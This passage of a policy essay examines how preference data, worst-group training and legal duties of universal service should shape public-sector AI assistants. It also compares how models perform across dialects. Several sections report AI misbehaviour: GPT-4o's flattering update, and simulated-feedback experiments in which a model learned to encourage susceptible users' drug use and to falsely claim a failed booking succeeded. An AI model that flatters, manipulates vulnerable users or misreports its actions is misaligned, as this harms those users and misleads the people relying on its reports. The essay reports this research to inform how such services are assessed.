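If a council collected 2,000 careful judgments from residents, it would be adding them to a model that already leans one way or another. The result is based on one-word answers to grand questions, which are very different from permit renewals, so 100,000 isn't a target. But it weakens the premise that raters determine the model's behavior. The base model also contributes, and a public body will often choose the base model without asking residents.

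### Answers that nobody sees

Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown, so if those answers all have the same character, even a perfectly representative sample of raters can't express a preference for anything else.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) measured how serious this is. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and picked one of four answers to each. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The other three covered a range of values, two at opposite ends and one balanced. Most of the researchers worked at Meta, which released the data as Community Alignment.

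The main analysis used two scales from research on the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other runs from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression. On the first scale, for example, a person who says they are struggling with a loss might get an answer that appeals to their faith or one that says healing takes time. Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 0 if it was traditional, 0.5 if balanced and 1 if secular. They scored the other scale the same way and averaged the scores for each person.

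In every country, people's averages varied widely around the middle. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same two scales. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the corner for secular and self-expressive values. Only 41% of human scores were at or above the lowest model score on both scales.

The other 59% of people may still get good answers. The prepared answers were designed to differ in their values, so the results probably overstate how much values matter when someone wants travel tips. The analysis also left out every case in which a participant preferred the default Llama answer. Some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi. The study is stronger evidence that models give similar answers than that most people object to the similarity.

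That sameness still limits what a model can learn from raters. Developers usually produce candidate answers by running one or more models several times with random variation. When Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four this way, 15% of sets contained at least one traditional answer and 30% contained at least one survival answer, averaged across models. If each answer has the same independent chance *q* of being traditional, four answers include at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁴, so a result of 15% implies that *q* is about 4%. At that rate, a rater would need to read 23 answers for a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one.

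In negatively correlated sampling, including one kind of answer among the candidates makes a second of the same kind less likely. Zhang and colleagues did this with a short instruction asking a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%.

They also tested whether the extra variety helps training. They used prompts from PRISM, a public dataset in which some 1,500 people from many countries talked to chatbots and scored the answers. GPT-4o simulated a rater who always prefers one particular value. With ordinary candidate responses, even ones from 21 different models, fine-tuning barely moved a model toward that value, and the fine-tuned model won only about half of its comparisons with the original. With negatively correlated candidates from a single model, it won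 roughly 70% to 90%. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, which may have inflated the higher figure, but it judged both conditions.

The candidate answers a public service shows residents are as likely to lack variety in reading level as in religion. If all four are written for confident readers, residents can only say which one they find least difficult. A council could instead ask for answers that differ in vocabulary, length and the number of steps spelled out. It wouldn't have to know in advance which was best, but somebody would have to think of varying those features.

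The Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, whom Meta recruited separately from the survey. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, versus 1% in PRISM. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see how much they disagree instead of inferring it from a pooled score.

### A panel chosen by lot

To get a representative group from an unrepresentative pool of volunteers, some citizens' assemblies use sortition, which means drawing members by lot within quotas for traits such as age and education. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applies this method to preference data under the name DemPO.

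The pool was 1,394 PRISM raters, who had supplied 57,750 usable comparisons. Quotas required the panel to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, to within 10% of each target. The largest panel that met the quotas had 145 members. Many panels of that size were possible, so the software chose one at random, with the odds set to give the rater least likely to be selected as high a chance as possible.

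The training objective begins with a single rater. Let ℓ be the loss on one comparison, such as the DPO loss, and let Nᵢ be the number of comparisons that rater i made. The rater's average loss is

Lᵢ = (1/Nᵢ) × (sum of ℓ over rater i's comparisons)

Taking this average first gives a rater with 10 comparisons as much influence as one with 100. It would have solved WebGPT's problem of five contractors supplying half the data. For a panel of k people, DemPO then minimizes

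L(panel) = (1/k) × (sum of Lᵢ over the panel's members)

A second version keeps everyone in the pool and weights each rater by πᵢ, the probability that the lottery would select that person:

L(weighted) = (1/k) × (sum of πᵢLᵢ over all raters)

Every panel has k members, so the probabilities πᵢ add up to k. The weighted loss therefore equals the average of the panel loss over all the panels the lottery might have drawn.

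Sana and colleagues compared the results with a statement of what Americans want from AI that didn't come from the same raters. They took it from *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which asked the public for principles instead of ratings. About 1,000 US adults, broadly representative by age, gender, income and geography, contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The average participant voted on about 38 statements, or roughly 3% of the total. The resulting constitution had 75 clauses.

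Asking for principles has an advantage for a public body because residents can read the result and object to it. But a model still has to apply each principle to particular answers, and it may do so differently than the people who voted would.

Sana and colleagues tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on data from the different sets of raters and gave them 3,000 questions, 40 for each clause. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and ranked the answers by how well they followed the clause. The model trained on the panel of 145 beat the model trained on the full pool in 61.8% of comparisons, and the weighted model beat the full-pool model in 52.0%, where 50% would mean no difference.

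Much of the panel's advantage probably came from something other than matching the population. The panel's model gained about 12 points over an even contest, while weighting gained 2. According to the equation, the target for weighting is the average of the targets for all possible panels. If matching the population explained the panel's gain, weighting should therefore have helped about as much.

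The panel's lead may have been luck, since Sana and colleagues trained on only one panel. Repetition could also explain it. They gave every model the same number of training steps, so the panel's model went through its 5,737 comparisons about 20 times, while the full pool's model went through its own twice. When they shortened the panel's training so that it changed the model about as much as the full pool's did, the panel stayed ahead by a somewhat smaller margin. Training on 145 raters picked at random, without quotas, would have been a better check, but they didn't do this.

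Even the 2-point gain may not be due to demographics. The weighted version counted each rater's average equally before applying the weights, whereas training on the full pool counted every comparison equally, which gave prolific raters more influence. A small demographic effect would also fit *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), which collected about 23,000 judgments of actions that either showed or went against a given trait. Raters favored a given trait at similar rates across all the demographic groups it recorded, though most participants lived in the United States or Britain.

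The evaluation has two further weaknesses. The AI judge may favor answers for reasons that the 1,000 Americans wouldn't share, and no human panel checked its rankings. Also, the panel resembled American adults in age, religion and education, but only 56 of its 145 members lived in the United States, while 27 lived in Britain. DemPO is a sensible way to decide whose judgments to count, but this experiment provides only weak evidence that it produces a better assistant.

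### What reweighting costs

The downside of correcting a skewed pool is easier to calculate than the benefit. In the permit example, early users supply 90% of the comparisons but make up half of the public. To correct this, a developer weights each judgment by its group's share of the public divided by that group's share of the data. A judgment from an early user gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a judgment from anyone else gets 0.5/0.1, or 5.

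Weighting makes the total less reliable because a few judgments now account for much of it. Survey statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 1,000 comparisons, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective size is 1,000²/2,778, or about 360. This means the 1,000 comparisons the developer paid for provide about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. In a simple poll, that would raise the margin of error from about 3 percentage points to 5.

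| Second group's share of 1,000 comparisons | Weight on each of its judgments | Effective number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 5 | 360 |
| 5% | 10 | 190 |
| 1% | 50 | 40 |
| 0% | No weight works | None for this target |

Recruiting more people from an underrepresented group is usually cheaper than giving extra weight to the few already in the pool. A developer with 1,000 comparisons from the 90/10 pool would need about 1,800 more from the same pool to match the information in 1,000 balanced comparisons, but only about 250 more if they all came from the second group. Recruiting from that group is therefore cheaper unless each of its judgments costs more than seven times as much as one from the pool. Home visits and interpreters might cost that much, but a stall in a library probably wouldn't.

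The table's figures are optimistic because they assume every comparison is independent. If five people made the second group's 100 comparisons, a weight of 5 magnifies their own quirks as well as the preferences they share with the rest of the group.

The problem in the last row is the most serious for a universal service. Weighting can't correct for a group that is absent from the data, because there are no judgments to weight. The absence is easy to miss when quotas cover only age, gender and education, because older people who rate chatbots online can fill the quota for their age group even if nobody who avoids the internet takes part. OpenAI funded experiments in public input to AI and reported that the digital divide remained hard to bridge and could skew the results. A public body that wants to hear from everyone will have to use telephones, paper and visits as well as an online panel.

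### Whether ratings are preferences at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't reflect real preferences. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up an opinion on the spot. If so, even a perfectly representative sample could produce noise, and the effort to ask the whole public would be wasted.

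PRISM includes pairs of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person. In about 20% of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, one participant gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help in dangerously overriding a reactor's controls. The requests differed only in wording.

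Raters' inconsistency also affected the overall results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters judged requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. An assistant that learned from the filtered data would presumably refuse more often, which matters to someone with an innocent question about medicines.

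Some of this inconsistency may come from the rating scale. Sana and colleagues treat PRISM scores as comparable only among answers that a person scored together, because a 50 in one conversation may not mean the same as a 50 in another. Asking people to choose between two answers avoids much of that problem. The scale could also partly explain the link between consistency and harshness, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, whatever they think. We therefore can't yet say that the consistent raters were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

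The objection also applies to the data that companies already use from early users and contractors, since demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. It is therefore a poor reason to prefer a narrow sample to a broad one, though it is a good reason to choose questions carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and they found the most obvious cases of missing preferences in content such as greetings, where people had little reason to prefer either answer.

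A council can cheaply test whether residents' preferences are stable by showing some of them the same pair of answers twice, a few weeks apart, with the order reversed. If they choose differently the second time, asking more residents won't fix the question. Even if their choices are stable, the council may need to ask again later, since many of the teams OpenAI funded found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. For an answer about renewing a permit, the council can skip the rating and ask people what they would do next, which doesn't require them to have a preference.

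## The case that duty, not approval, should set the target

Suppose a council surveys a perfectly representative panel of residents and tunes its assistant to give the answers they like best. A resident who is behind on council tax may still give a high rating to a soothing answer that leaves out the date of the court hearing. The council owes that resident correct, usable help, however they or most people would rate it. On this view, a service's legal duties should set the target for its behavior, and ratings are only evidence of whether it meets that target.

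The argument rests partly on the claim that people sometimes approve of answers that don't help them. It also rests on the claim that, even if every rating reflected the rater's own interests, adding up the ratings would let small gains for many people outweigh large losses for a few. A duty owed to everyone limits when such gains can justify such losses.

### What the law requires

English common law required people in certain trades, including innkeepers and carriers, to serve anyone who asked and could pay. In *Lane v. Cotton* (1701), Chief Justice John Holt gave the example of a blacksmith who refuses to shoe a traveler's horse. He thought the traveler could sue because the smith had offered his trade to the public. American courts later applied the principle to gas, water and telephone companies, which had to supply everyone in their area on reasonable terms.

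The duty to serve everyone covers the water or gas itself, so it applies only by analogy to a chatbot that explains the bill. The analogy is closer if the chatbot becomes the only way to ask for a connection, because a customer who can't use it then can't get water.

The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) traces American universal service to the Communications Act of 1934, which aimed to bring wire and radio services, "so far as possible, to all the people of the United States". Congress added section 254 in 1996, and the official text on GovInfo includes the principle that quality services should be available at just, reasonable and affordable rates. Another of the 1996 goals, according to the Wyoming Public Service Commission, is that people in low-income, rural and high-cost areas should get services at rates reasonably comparable to those in cities.

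Section 254 supports telecommunications services, so it too applies to an AI assistant only by analogy, and one part of it fits poorly with the duty view. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides which services to support, it must consider whether a substantial majority of residential customers already subscribe to them, so the choices of earlier customers help determine what everyone else is owed.

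The European Union's rules also concern the connection. The European Electronic Communications Code of 2018 requires member states to ensure that all consumers can get adequate broadband and a voice service at an affordable price. The broadband must support a list of uses that includes online banking, job searches and eGovernment services. The Code could therefore entitle someone to a line that loads a benefits assistant without entitling them to an answer they understand.

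British equality law binds public bodies that use an assistant. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity, which includes taking steps to meet different groups' needs. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that a police force had breached this duty by using facial recognition software without checking for itself whether it was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer kept details of its training data confidential, but the court held that this didn't relieve the force of its duty. A council that buys an assistant without knowing who its raters were would be in a similar position.

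The equality duty still leaves large gaps for people who can't follow an answer. It requires an authority to consider equality but not to achieve any particular result, although a separate duty to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people does require action. The equality duty also covers only listed characteristics, such as age, disability, race and sex, which don't include income, schooling or reading ability.

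The United States has loosened its rules on language access. Executive Order 14224, which President Trump signed in March 2025, made English the official language and revoked an order from 2000 that required federal agencies to give people with limited English meaningful access to their services. The new order lets agency heads decide whether to keep offering services in other languages.

An executive order can't repeal a statute, so Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 still bars recipients of federal money, such as states and cities, from discriminating by national origin. But in December 2025 the Justice Department removed the ban on unintentional discrimination from its Title VI regulations, which makes it harder to challenge an assistant that serves Spanish speakers badly by accident. Title VI also doesn't cover federal agencies' own services, so the 2000 order had been the main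 general rule on language for a service like a federal tax assistant.

### A floor and an average

A duty to everyone can favor a different assistant from the one with the best average. Suppose that 80% of residents belong to a majority and 20% to a minority, and that a council can choose among three styles of answer. (The figures, again, are invented.)

| Style | Works for the majority | Works for the minority | Average | Floor |
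|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 88.0% | 60% |
| B | 88% | 80% | 86.4% | 80% |
| C | 81% | 81% | 81.0% | 81% |

Style A has the best average. Among 1,000 residents it fails 120 people, 40 from the majority and 80 from the minority. Style B fails 136, of whom 96 are from the majority and 40 from the minority. Moving from A to B therefore helps 40 people and lets down 56 others. To justify it, the council has to think that a failure in the minority matters at least 1.4 times as much as one in the majority. That could well be true if the minority are people who have nobody else to ask, but the percentages alone can't settle it. (If the majority were less than about 74% of residents, B would have the better average too.)

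A rule that considers only the worst-served group would choose style C. Compared with B, C helps two more people in the minority but fails 56 more in the majority, which few people would defend. Universal service laws don't require this, only service that is adequate or reasonably comparable. A council could express that standard as a rule to pick the style with the best average among those that work for at least 80% of every group, which would select B.

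The conflict shrinks if the assistant can tell which answer someone needs, perhaps by asking one short question. Giving A to the majority and B to the minority would work for 92% of residents overall and at least 80% of each group.

### Training for the worst-served group

Standard preference tuning tends to select A because it optimizes an average. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, replaced the average with a minimum. Let F(u, π) be the average reward that group u's own reward model gives to the answers of an assistant π. Training looks for the assistant that maximizes

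(the smallest F(u, π) of any group) − β × (how far π has strayed from the starting model)

where β is again the strength of the penalty for straying.

This requires a reward model for each group, and developers often don't know what the groups are. Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups by assigning each rater to whichever reward model best predicts that rater's choices, retraining each model on its assigned raters, and repeating until the assignments settle. The data must therefore record who made each choice. In each round of reinforcement learning, they find the group with the lowest score and adjust the assistant to raise that score.

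They also proved a lower limit on how badly a single reward model serves a group. The limit rises with how distinctive the group's preferences are, and it is proportional to 1 − η, where η is the group's share of the raters. Small groups with unusual preferences therefore have the most to lose. In an experiment with GPT-4 playing the raters, they trained single reward models on different mixtures of two groups and measured how often each model predicted a group's choices:

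| Majority raters per minority rater | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Guessing would score 50%. Most of the decline came when the groups went from equal in size to a ratio of two to one, so a group doesn't have to be tiny to lose its influence.

Tuning for the least satisfied group seemed to help. On three datasets, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned this way beat its starting version in 56% to 60% of comparisons when GPT-4 judged by the minority's preferences. A model tuned with a single reward model, trained on ten times as much majority as minority data, won 45% or 46%. The majority groups did slightly better as well.

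But the MaxMin version appears to have used balanced data, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model also trained on equal groups. MaxMin's lead for the minority then shrinks to between 2 and 8 percentage points. With only 50 test prompts, chance could easily explain differences of that size. Much of the benefit may have come from having enough minority raters.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied the worst-group idea to direct preference optimization (DPO). Training looks for the policy π that minimizes the highest DPO loss on any group's comparisons. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and, after each comparison, multiplies that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η now stands for a step size. It then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. (This description omits a correction for group size.) With η at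 0.5, two groups that start with equal weights and have steady losses of 0.2 and 0.6 would have weights of 12% and 88% after ten rounds.

Reweighting data to match the population doesn't account for how well the assistant serves each group. If two groups each make up half of both the public and the data, each keeps a weight of 50%, even if the assistant serves one of them badly. In a synthetic test by Ramesh and colleagues with equally large groups, correcting for group size made no difference, while their method reduced the worst group's loss.

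Ramesh and colleagues also tuned a small Google model, Gemma-2B, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Their method improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. If they numbered the countries in the order they listed them, the two worst served at the start were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had supplied the most data. They attribute the gap to the starting model, which was worse at recognizing those groups' preferred answers. A public body could therefore recruit plenty of raters from a group and still end up with an assistant that serves that group poorly.

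The method includes each person's group in the prompt, but a council may not know that group or be allowed to ask about it. Ramesh and colleagues also warn that the method offers little when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn, and that it can lower average performance. They suggest a setting that balances worst-case against average performance, but leave open how to choose it.

More recent work tries to raise the worst group's score with less harm to other groups. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) keeps a running score of how well a model has matched each group, and gives lagging groups more weight without ignoring the rest. For two groups with running scores of 0.8 and 0.7, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73. In tests on survey questions with three small models, this improved the worst group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging. It usually beat training on the worst group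 alone, even on the worst group's score. In one exception, where a Llama model ranked survey answers for American demographic groups, training on the worst group alone gave that group a score of 0.294, against 0.285 with *APPA*, but the average across groups was only 0.434, against 0.499. The targets were another model's predictions of each group's answers, so these scores only indirectly reflect real people's opinions.

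Other researchers keep the groups' preferences separate. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters who wanted concise, detailed or formal answers. A pooled reward model agreed with them 46.9% of the time, worse than guessing, while separate models for inferred groups reached 67.9%. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 points to 9.6. Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the pooled model's failure to majority dominance, but each group had 20 raters, so the experiment is better evidence that conflicting preferences can make a pooled model inaccurate even without a majority. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) scores each answer against the rewards of its own preference group instead of reweighting the data, and *Fairness Aware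 Reward Optimization* (2026) adds fairness constraints to reward-model training.

All these experiments concern how well a model matches a group's tastes or opinions. A duty to serve is more about whether answers are complete and usable. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO*. They left the models unchanged and chose among 55 system prompts, which are standing instructions that a public body can write itself. An AI judge scored the answers for missing substance, completeness and how easily someone could act on them. The questions came in 24 versions that differed in language and in signs of low financial or health literacy, among other things.

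Xu and colleagues gave each instruction a weight, and chose the weights to minimize t, where

- every group's expected loss, on every measure, is at most t;
- the average loss is at most 1.005 times that of the instruction with the best average.

The second condition rules out choices like style C. In tests on five models and two subjects, medicine and consumer finance, this approach reduced the worst loss by an average of 13.7% and the mean loss by 13.1%, compared with no added instruction. These reductions are similar, so most of the benefit probably came from having a good instruction at all. Still, in all ten combinations of model and subject, the weakest quarter of results was better than with any method that picked a single instruction.

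One way to apply such weights is to draw an instruction at random for each conversation. In the permit example, tossing a coin between the terse answer and the plain steps would satisfy 50% of each group, while giving everyone plain steps would satisfy 30% of the least satisfied group. Random draws fit poorly with a duty to each person, because the same resident could get a usable answer one day and an unusable one the next.

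### What approval rewards

Worst-group training still uses preferences if its reward models learn from ratings. It can protect a small group from being outvoted, but it can't help when people approve of answers that are bad for them.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with a GPT-4o update that it withdrew because the model flattered users. OpenAI believes that new thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users, together with other changes, weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding flattery in check. Its Model Spec explicitly discouraged flattery, but none of its pre-launch tests was designed to measure it. OpenAI launched the update despite expert testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong. It has since committed to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if A/B tests look good. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes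 the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and concedes that one default can't suit every preference among 500 million weekly users.

Meta has published a more detailed account of what goes wrong with such signals. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the models behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up, or would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. They found four biases:

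- Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and then rewarded the concrete answer that followed, so the predictor favored long answers over questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so it favored flattery.
- The balance of positive and negative ratings varied by type of conversation, so it could predict a rating from the topic without judging the answer.
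- It relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed before the latest answer.

The bias against clarifying questions would be especially harmful in a benefits office, where the right reply is often to ask whether the claimant lives alone. The effect of topic on ratings matters too, because people asking about a rejected claim presumably give fewer thumbs-up than people asking when the park opens, however good the answers are.

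At Meta, a reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12 higher in more than 70% of comparisons, but engagement fell in the live test. Nie and colleagues kept using the thumbs and continuation predictions, but only to help select training examples. The result suggests that predicted approval is unreliable even for a company that wants to please users. It isn't a direct test of whether approval tracks useful help, because Meta's aim was engagement.

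*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Meta trained versions of its general assistant partly on heart-emoji reactions. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Its tone became bubblier, and too much optimization for hearts could produce repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users had left a heart on only about one message in a thousand, and the model that predicted hearts sometimes penalized appropriate refusals. A council regularly has to tell people that they don't qualify for something, and such answers are unlikely to attract many hearts.

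Average approval can also hide serious harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as a temptation to use drugs. Some users were susceptible, meaning they gave positive feedback when the chatbot encouraged the behavior, and their background descriptions implied they were gullible or dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

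In another setting, a ticket-booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the model learned to pretend that the booking had succeeded. The same incentive would exist for an assistant that submits benefit forms, because a resident who thinks the form was submitted is likely to be pleased until the payment fails to arrive.

The users and their ratings were simulated, and the user descriptions may have made susceptible people easier to spot than they would be in reality. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of manipulation can develop, but not how common it is in commercial assistants. A public body still has reason to test for it specifically. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, and two attempted remedies, extra safety training and filtering by an AI judge, sometimes made the manipulation subtler.

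Praise in real conversations has a related weakness. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found in two collections of chat logs that the messages whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample. Some users were praising a model for granting a request it should have refused. Complaints were more informative because they often explained what was wrong with the answer, but training on them helped with short test questions and not with longer, more complex ones.

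Approval data is still useful. OpenAI reports that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a service could investigate the answer that received it without training the assistant to avoid giving that answer.

### Whether duties are too vague to train on

A developer can't train a model on the words "due regard", while a rating, whatever its faults, may seem to at least give a definite number.

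In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court considered a related complaint that section 254 gave the FCC too much authority. HWG's *Supreme Court Rules That Universal Service Fund Satisfies Non Delegation Test* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that the Court rejected the challenge by six votes to three in June 2025. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion found that the section provides "determinate standards" for running the program. This is only modest support for the duty view, because the Court was deciding whether Congress had sufficiently limited an agency's power, and a law can do that without settling which of two answers about a permit is better.

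People can turn a duty into specific items that a judge can check. Xu and colleagues wrote 60 consumer-finance questions, each with a checklist of the key information a useful answer should include, and had finance experts review them. They used the same checklist however someone phrased the question, so the answer to a confused question had to have as much substance as the answer to an expert one. On 250 responses, an AI judge's ratings exactly matched a trained finance annotator's 80% to 92% of the time, depending on the measure. For permits, a council could list the fee, the deadline, the documents required and a way to apply without the internet. It would also need to test separately whether people understand the answer, since an answer can contain every item and still be hard to read.

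Narrow requirements can be quite easy to train once somebody has noticed the problem. Meta's character models often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi, and the reward model was biased toward English answers. Nie and colleagues collected examples of the failure and new comparisons to correct the bias, and the error rate on a deliberately hard test fell from 75% to 1.5%. OpenAI had a written rule against flattery but no such test, and it still launched a flattering version of GPT-4o, which suggests that a written rule alone is not enough.

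A council can't use a checklist to decide how many majority users it should be willing to let down for each minority user it helps. The equality duty leaves that choice largely to the council. But a council that tunes for the average is still making the choice, because averaging sets the ratio at one to one.

### Whether officials know what people need

Officials may write the wrong checklist. Han and colleagues used users' reactions because expert raters follow guidelines that may not reflect what everyday users care about. An official who has never struggled with a form could easily insist on legal precision that makes an answer harder to follow. A department might also define success as fewer phone calls, which an assistant could achieve by discouraging people until they give up.

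Duties can also leave people out. When the FCC implemented section 254, it considered requests to promote affordable service for other groups, including minorities and community organizations, but declined to extend support beyond those the section identified (Federal Register, 1997). The British equality duty similarly omits people who read poorly but have no listed characteristic. A public body that trained only for the groups named in law could meet its legal duties without improving service for some of the people served worst.

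This objection is a good reason to keep asking people, for example through representative panels, but it doesn't make their approval the target. Officials can decide that residents should be able to renew a permit on time, then find out from residents whether the answers enable them to do it. Records of returned forms and successful appeals can help, but they leave out people who gave up before applying, so the council would have to find those people some other way. If residents keep failing with an answer that meets every item on the checklist, the checklist is probably wrong.

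Officials' mistakes are also easier to challenge than those of an unknown group of raters. Residents can challenge a published standard through their councillors or in court, but they usually can't find out whose ratings shaped a commercial assistant. Challenging the standard is only worthwhile, though, if the public body controls it. According to SCOTUSblog's *Schools, Health & Libraries Broadband Coalition v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court upheld the American scheme partly because the FCC kept all decision-making authority and relied on the company that administers the fund only for non-binding advice. By analogy, a council could take a developer's advice on what makes a good answer, but it would have to make the final decision itself.

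## Whether assistants work as well in every dialect

A council owes the same help to a resident who writes in dialect as to one who writes in standard English. If the dialect writer gets worse answers, the remedy depends on the cause. Preference tuning may have caused the gap, perhaps because raters rarely saw dialect or marked it down. It may instead have narrowed the gap, since raters reward a model for working out what people mean. Or it may have barely changed a gap the model had already learned from web text.

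The case for asking the whole public for preferences is strongest if raters caused the gap in performance between dialects, because new raters could then help to close it. The view that one tuning can serve everyone can hold only if the gap is small. If public services have a duty to serve everyone, a council has to find out how large the gap is in its own service, whatever caused it.

### One question in two dialects

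Much of the research concerns African American English, which has its own regular grammar and, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), more than 30 million speakers. Researchers write the same question in Standard American English and in African American English, then compare how a model handles the two. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, used this pair:

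- What is identity theft?
- What identity theft?

African American English often omits *is*, and a program applied that rule to produce the second question. If the meaning stays the same, any difference in how well a model answers should come from the wording. The weak point is the translation, which can shift the meaning slightly or produce a sentence no speaker would write.

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, checked whether the texts in such pairs had the same meaning by using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts' meanings are similar. On a scale where identical texts score 1, rule-based translations scored above 0.98, human rewrites of tweets scored 0.92, and unrelated texts averaged 0.41. But Yang measured accuracy on a different set of texts, and a pair could score high despite a small difference that matters in a logic problem.

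### How far accuracy falls

A 2024 study by Fleisig and colleagues, cited by Mire and colleagues, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 performed worse on some dialects of English than on others.

Yang tested eight newer models on 1,200 problems in programming, logic, mathematics and planning, each written in both dialects. All eight had lower overall scores in African American English, whether or not they reasoned step by step. These are some of the results with step-by-step reasoning:

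| Model | Correct in Standard American English | Correct in African American English | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 |

GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, but its result suggests that the gap isn't confined to small open models. Its error rate rose from 8.9% to 12.0%, so someone writing in African American English would get about a third more wrong answers. These were exam-style problems, so the gap on questions about permits could be larger or smaller.

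Unfamiliar spelling probably doesn't explain all of it. In a separate test on nine small open models, Yang compared dialect with translation into other languages and with random noise, such as swapped letters, missing letters and odd capitals. African American English lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, while the other changes lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points, even though one kind of noise deleted 15% of the characters.

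### Where the gap appears

Yang also looked for differences at each stage of building a model, mostly in small open models because researchers can inspect their internals.

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Building" may be one token while "buildin" becomes three, and African American English took about 0.07 more tokens per word on average. To test whether this lowered accuracy, Yang made nine models read the problems one character at a time. The accuracy gap widened for five models and narrowed for four, so how a model splits text when it reads a question doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap.

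After pretraining alone, nine models had an average loss about 0.56 higher on text in African American English than on text in standard English. They typically gave the correct next token a little over half the probability that they gave it in standard English (e^(−0.56) ≈ 0.57). Raters can't have caused this difference, because the models had no preference tuning.

Yang also compared gradients, the adjustments that a piece of text would make to a model during training. If dialect made no difference to a model, the dialect and standard English versions of a problem would produce similar gradients. Their similarity averaged 0.35, compared with 0.57 for unrelated problems in standard English. Unrelated standard English problems still share spelling and grammar, which makes this gap less striking. Deleting 15% of the characters from a standard English problem lowered the similarity about as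 much, to 0.36.

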